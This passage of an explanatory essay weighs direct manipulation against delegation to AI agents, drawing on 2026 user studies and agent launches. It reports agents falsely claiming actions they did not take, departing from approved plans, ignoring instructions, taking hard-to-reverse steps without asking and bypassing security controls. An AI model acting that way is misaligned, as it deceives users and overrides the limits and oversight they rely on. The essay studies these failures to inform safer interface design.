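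Christopher Miller, a human factors researcher who was open to treating machines as teammates, gave Shneiderman some support on how users behave. He wrote in the same discussion that when he hits his thumb with a hammer he blames himself, but when a computer or robot does something harmful he is more likely to blame it. Miller took this as a reason to study machines as teammates, because users already treat them that way. Shneiderman had feared this tendency since the 1990s. Michael Rayo of Ohio State University, however, warned that calling these machines tools hides their effect on how people think.

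### Control panels for language models

Shneiderman applied his approach to language models in a keynote in March 2026 and in a short paper dated 30 April, *Control panels to clarify user intent with Large Language Models* (2026). Most chatbots start with an empty box. He argued that this gives little help to people who aren't yet sure what they want, and that most ChatGPT users don't know it has 25 built-in styles. In his design, the user still types a request, but can also choose goals, styles, tones and formats from a panel beside it. Someone could ask for a coming-of-age story set in Seattle in 1960 and tick "fiction" and "optimistic", or learn from the panel that they could ask for a sonnet. AI could set the defaults and make recommendations.

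Shneiderman had made much the same argument against command languages, except that anyone can type "make it funnier" without learning a code. People may still not know what they could ask for, and a list of options helps with that. He also said that such controls make actions easy to reverse, but Mishra's doubt about undo applies here too if changing the tone makes the model write a new text.

Before the conference, Shneiderman had written to Chirag Shah, who studies how people search for information, that any computing machine is "just a tool (or a supertool)". Shah replied that this described the systems correctly but might understate the practical stakes. In his view, AI systems, unlike a hammer, change what users believe they know, weaken their motivation to learn, and blur who deserves credit and who is accountable, because companies deploy them as if they had agency. He added that "supertool"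 captured this well and that he wished he had used the word.

Shneiderman's panel addresses part of Shah's objection by removing the suggestion that a humanlike agent is on the other side of the screen. But a student who gets a finished essay by ticking boxes may learn no more than one who gets it by typing a sentence. Shah suggested a competition to build a search interface that was useful and measurably better for learning than an empty box. Shneiderman quoted the suggestion, but his paper reports no experiment. He says he believes people would take on more ambitious tasks and experts would become "SuperExperts".

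The panel also works only before the model starts, by shaping the prompt. It has no controls for watching a task that runs for hours, stopping it halfway or undoing a step. Ryen White, whose writing on search agents Shneiderman had discussed in the keynote, told him afterwards that questions of control were especially interesting now that AI could handle long, complex tasks. Shneiderman had already described some of the features such tasks would need, including progress indicators and completion reports in his 2020 principles and audit trails in his control centers, but the 2026 design uses none of these.

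## What studies of AI agents show on the disputed points

In September 2026 Meta and OpenAI each launched an agent that closely fits the description Maes gave in 1997. Meta's Muse turns a goal into a personalised plan and then, in the company's words, "advances the work on its own", which can include filling in forms and negotiating for its owner (ABC News, *Meta launches personal AI agent, Muse, emphasizes safety and privacy*, 2026). Meta's *Introducing Muse* (2026) also describes it as proactive and says it suggests ideas. OpenAI's Dots are always on, and each has its own cloud computer (TechSpot, *OpenAI takes on Meta Muse with always-on Dots agents*). Depending on which accounts the user connects, they can browse the web, send emails and make purchases on their own initiative (Forlini, *OpenAI ramps up fight with Meta Muse*, 2026).

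Maes also wanted an agent to know its user's habits and to adapt as they changed. Muse and Dots have plenty to learn from because they can access emails, logins and calendars, according to Parvez (2026), in *OpenAI Dot vs. Meta Muse*. Both are too new for anyone to know how well they adapt over months or years. Maes compared using an agent to relying on travel agents and mechanics, and OpenAI's chief executive made a similar comparison at the launch of Dots when he talked about delegating to an engineer or a chief of staff, according to CBS News' *Sam Altman unveils "dots," OpenAI's new AI personal agent*.

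More than 10 million people in the US and Canada set up accounts for Meta's Muse agent in its first month and a half, according to CNA's *Meta puts Muse agent at heart of AI strategy* (2026). OpenAI first offered Dots to people paying $100 a month, then opened them to $20 subscribers on 2 December. Coding agents have a longer record. *Babysitting AI Agents* (Mittal, Neville and colleagues, 2026) cites an analysis by the AI company Anthropic, which found that the share of interactions where users delegated a task to its coding agent rose from 27% in January 2025 to 39% that August.

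Maes was right that many people would try delegating once the software was good enough. But people who are keen to delegate may still have little control over what happens next, as some guests at the Kasbah trial discovered when their agents overspent.

### Saving work

In *Delegating or Doing?*, Dizon, Sta. Maria and colleagues (2026) came close to testing Shneiderman's kind of interface against Maes's. They built a website for managing posts, users and user roles, and added a chat assistant that could carry out the same operations as the buttons and forms. Seventy-three undergraduates worked through 16 short tasks, such as editing a post or deleting a user. One group had only the graphical interface, a second could use either the interface or the assistant, and a third had both but was told to rely on the assistant as much as possible.

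| Group | Students | Mean time per task | Mean clicks per task |
|---|---|---|---|
| Interface only | 23 | 48.2 s | 9.99 |
| Interface and assistant | 25 | 51.9 s | 8.05 |
| Told to prefer the assistant | 25 | 46.6 s | 5.71 |

The differences in clicks were statistically significant, but the differences in time were not (*p* = 0.77). Students told to prefer the assistant clicked 43% less than those without one, but presumably they spent much of the time this saved typing requests and waiting for replies.

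This is a weak test of Maes's case. She wanted to delegate jobs that people have no time for, and an agent can save little time on a job that takes 48 seconds. The students also had to stay at the screen. The assistant ran on Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite, a small model that the researchers chose partly for its speed and low cost, so a stronger model might have done better, though it might also have been slower.

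The students also used the assistant little, averaging fewer than 0.4 messages per task, even though half of those who had it were told to prefer it. Some delegated many tasks and others almost none, and differences between people accounted for about half the variation. The table therefore shows the effect of having an assistant available, which could be smaller than the effect of delegating a task.

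There is better evidence that agents can now do longer personal tasks. OpenAI's *LifeVal* benchmark, introduced in November 2026, covers jobs such as finding childcare, managing finances and dealing with government paperwork. According to a Korean-language summary on the PyTorchKR forum (2026), it has 169 tasks, on which GPT-5.2 averaged 49.3% and the later GPT-6 Astra 80.6%. OpenAI didn't publish the full task list or the scoring method, so outsiders can't reproduce the figures.

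A benchmark score also leaves out the time a person spends explaining the job and checking the result. Mittal and colleagues paraphrase a Reddit user who had to watch an agent so closely that the work took several times longer than doing it by hand.

### Seeing what was done

In direct manipulation, users see the object itself change. Someone who delegates a task often has only the agent's account of what it did, which may be wrong.

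Mittal and colleagues collected 163,487 posts written between January 2025 and June 2026 from eight Reddit communities, most of them about coding agents or AI models. They used a language model to pick out complaints about how an agent had handled a delegated task, and found 6,623. In 10.3% of these, the agent had given a false account of its actions. One user discovered that an agent had left one of 15 files unchanged after reporting that it had changed it. In another 11.5%, the agent had departed from the expected course, such as a plan the user had approved.

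These percentages are shares of complaints, so they don't measure how often agents fail. People rarely post about a task that went smoothly, and they can't complain about a false report they never noticed. Another reason for caution is that when the researchers later asked 73 experienced agent users which failures they had met, the answers bore almost no relation to how common each failure was on Reddit.

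In that survey, each participant read scenarios illustrating five of the 23 types of failure and rated how serious each would be and how easy it would be to notice. Participants tended to rate the more severe types as harder to notice (the rank correlation between severity and ease of noticing was −0.61). Bypassing a security control, taking a consequential step without asking, and falsely reporting an action were all in the severe and hard-to-notice group.

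If that is right, it supports Shneiderman's emphasis on visibility, because users would be least likely to notice the most serious failures. However, participants who had experienced a failure rated it as less serious and easier to notice than those who only thought it plausible, so some of the correlation could come from people fearing failures they hadn't experienced. Participants who remembered a failure were also likely to rate it as noticeable because they could only remember failures they had noticed.

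Those participants were experienced users, and beginners may notice less. In *Why Johnny Can't Use Agents*, Shome, Krishnan and Das (2026) watched 31 people new to agents use two commercial products, Operator and Manus, to plan a holiday, make slides or budget a stipend. Fourteen ran into at least one operational error. Operator often froze without an error message, and some participants didn't realise anything had gone wrong. Others blamed the website, their own computer's security settings or themselves. This self-blame is the reverse of Shneiderman's worry that people would blame the machine for human errors.

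Manus, by contrast, displayed such a detailed log of its work that one participant found the amount of information almost overwhelming. Others wanted progress updates but had trouble picking out the important steps. A patient user can reconstruct what happened from a log, but can't see it at a glance.

The specific faults may be out of date, because Operator was a research preview that OpenAI has since folded into ChatGPT agent, according to a July 2025 note in its *Introducing Operator* (2025). But Mittal and colleagues make much the same complaint about the raw logs in current products. They suggest that interfaces group an agent's actions by goal, and afterwards give users screenshots or short replays as evidence independent of the agent's own report.

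Dizon and colleagues' website had a simple version of this. After each successful action, the page jumped to the record the assistant had changed so students could check it. The study had no group without this feature, so it can't show how much the feature helped.

### Undoing mistakes

Shneiderman wanted actions to be reversible so that people could experiment. People can't unsend most emails, and a purchase may at best be refundable. Irreversible actions would be less of a worry if people took the risky steps themselves instead of leaving them to an agent.

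Dizon and colleagues expected their students to do that, but found little sign of it. The students sent the assistant an average of 0.39 messages on tasks that involved deleting something, about the same as on tasks that only involved reading. The averages were 0.35 for creating records and 0.25 for updating them. The differences between the four kinds of task were not statistically significant.

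The researchers call this result inconclusive, because a count of messages can't show whether students took more care over deletions. The students also had little to lose, since the deletions were assigned tasks on a site built for the experiment. People might be warier with their own files, but a designer would be unwise to rely on that.

In 4.2% of the Reddit complaints, an agent had taken a consequential or hard-to-reverse action without asking, while in 1.2% it had asked needlessly. People are probably more likely to post about an action they didn't want than about an unnecessary question, so the ratio doesn't prove that agents ask too rarely. The survey is more useful here because participants rated the severity of each problem, giving needless questions an average of only 1.9 out of 5 and bypassing security controls 4.2. Under Horvitz's rule, such a large difference in severity favours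 asking more often.

OpenAI took this approach with ChatGPT agent in July 2025. It designed the agent to ask permission before "actions of consequence" and to let users interrupt or stop a task at any point (MacRumors, 2025). VentureBeat listed other precautions, including confirmation prompts before the agent submitted a form or sent an email, and a Watch Mode that paused the work if the user became inactive. Watch Mode requires the user to supervise, the chore Maes wanted agents to remove. Confirmation prompts are less demanding, but they only help if the user reads them and understands what will happen next.

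Neither precaution helps after a mistake, when users need a way to restore what was there before. Programmers often have one. A participant in the survey by Mittal and colleagues used git, a program that keeps earlier versions of files, to see everything an agent had changed, then discarded all of it and made the intended fix by hand. Another left an overbuilt change out of the main project. The first rated the failure as slightly serious and the second as not at all serious, and both expected to delegate again.

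The researchers were surprised that these ratings didn't reflect the work lost. One explanation is that the mistakes wasted time but did no lasting damage. Git restores the earlier files exactly, so it meets Shneiderman's standard for reversibility and avoids Mishra's objection to an "undo" that only generates something similar. These are two people's accounts, and both concern work that was easy to isolate. A user has no equivalent way to undo a tactless email that an agent has sent to a customer.

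Both research teams propose ways to make delegated work safer. Dizon and colleagues recommend confirmation steps, previews of pending changes and reversible operations, with safeguards at least as strong for the agent as for someone clicking buttons. Mittal and colleagues suggest interactive dry runs, which would let users preview and correct the whole workflow before anything happened. Neither team tested its proposals, so the support for them comes from the problems the teams observed and from older experience with ordinary interfaces.

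### Steering long tasks

A simpler way than a dry run to get agreement before a long task is to have the agent write a plan for the user to approve. Gaole He, Gianluca Demartini and Ujwal Gadiraju studied this in 2025 with everyday tasks such as booking flights and paying by credit card. Dizon and colleagues summarise the findings: the agents did well when the plan was good and users stayed involved while it ran, but trust suffered easily when a plan only looked plausible. So users still needed to pay attention after approving a plan.

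Approval also achieves little if the agent then does something else, as one Reddit user said happened. Among the agents of 1997, a Kasbah seller with a minimum price of $9 could not accept $8, because the limit was part of the program. A language model's plan, by contrast, is only text that the model is supposed to follow. For the user's approval to work like a setting on one of Shneiderman's control panels, other software has to enforce it, for example by denying the agent access to anything the plan doesn't mention.

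When Mittal and colleagues asked survey participants how they would prevent a failure in future, the most common answer, at 36%, was to change the instructions. But 13% of the Reddit complaints were about agents ignoring explicit instructions. Participants turned to permissions more often when an agent had overstepped its authority, and to checking the work themselves when it had misreported what it did.

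Agents seem to follow instructions better than they used to. Failures to follow instructions or plans, or to keep up with changing circumstances, fell from 31% of complaints at the start of the period to 21% at the end. Complaints about agents that wasted resources or stopped at the wrong time became a larger share. In one such case, an agent stuck in a loop apologised 64 times and tried to stop itself 294 times. Mittal and colleagues think people may be giving agents bigger jobs as the models get better at following instructions, which would create more opportunities to waste time and money.

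Users need to be able to change a task's direction once it is under way. Several of the beginners Shome and colleagues watched asked for a pause or stop button, or for finer control. Manus accepted new instructions while it was working, but some people didn't notice the invitation to send them or feared that a message would derail it. Manus and Operator both let users take over the agent's computer, but some people misunderstood this feature. When Operator prompted one participant to take over and sign in to a slide-making website, the participant thought Operator was handing the job back.

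When the first result was poor, several people thought it would be quicker to start again than to ask for corrections. One noticed that removing a block of text from a slide seemed to take longer than creating the seven other slides. Others wanted to edit the slides themselves because they could see what was wrong more easily than they could describe it. Their reason is close to Shneiderman's original case for direct manipulation, although they wanted to use it to finish work an agent had started.

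Most participants were still pleased. On a standard usability questionnaire, average scores for the two products ranged from about 70 to 91 out of 100, depending on the task. One participant said an agent had produced slides that would otherwise have taken weeks. The researchers had chosen simple tasks they knew the agents could do, and they suspected the agents' novelty contributed to the positive reactions.

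Some long tasks may need no steering, because the user can throw away a bad result. An agent can then save time even if it fails more often than it succeeds. Suppose, using invented numbers, that a task would take a researcher three hours, and that an agent completes it 40% of the time and otherwise produces nothing useful. If describing the task and checking the result take half an hour in total, delegating it saves an average of 42 minutes (0.4 × 3 hours, minus 30 minutes).

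The calculation assumes that the researcher can recognise which attempts failed. Experienced researchers are well placed to do this if they could have done the work themselves. Many users of Muse and Dots will be less able to check, particularly if they delegate a job because they don't know how to do it. An unnoticed failure could easily waste more than 72 minutes.

Completion rates also don't measure how an agent completed a task. Mittal and colleagues cite research by Pochampally and colleagues on "delegation regret", which found that users often regretted delegating when an agent went beyond what they had authorised, even when they rated the final result a success.
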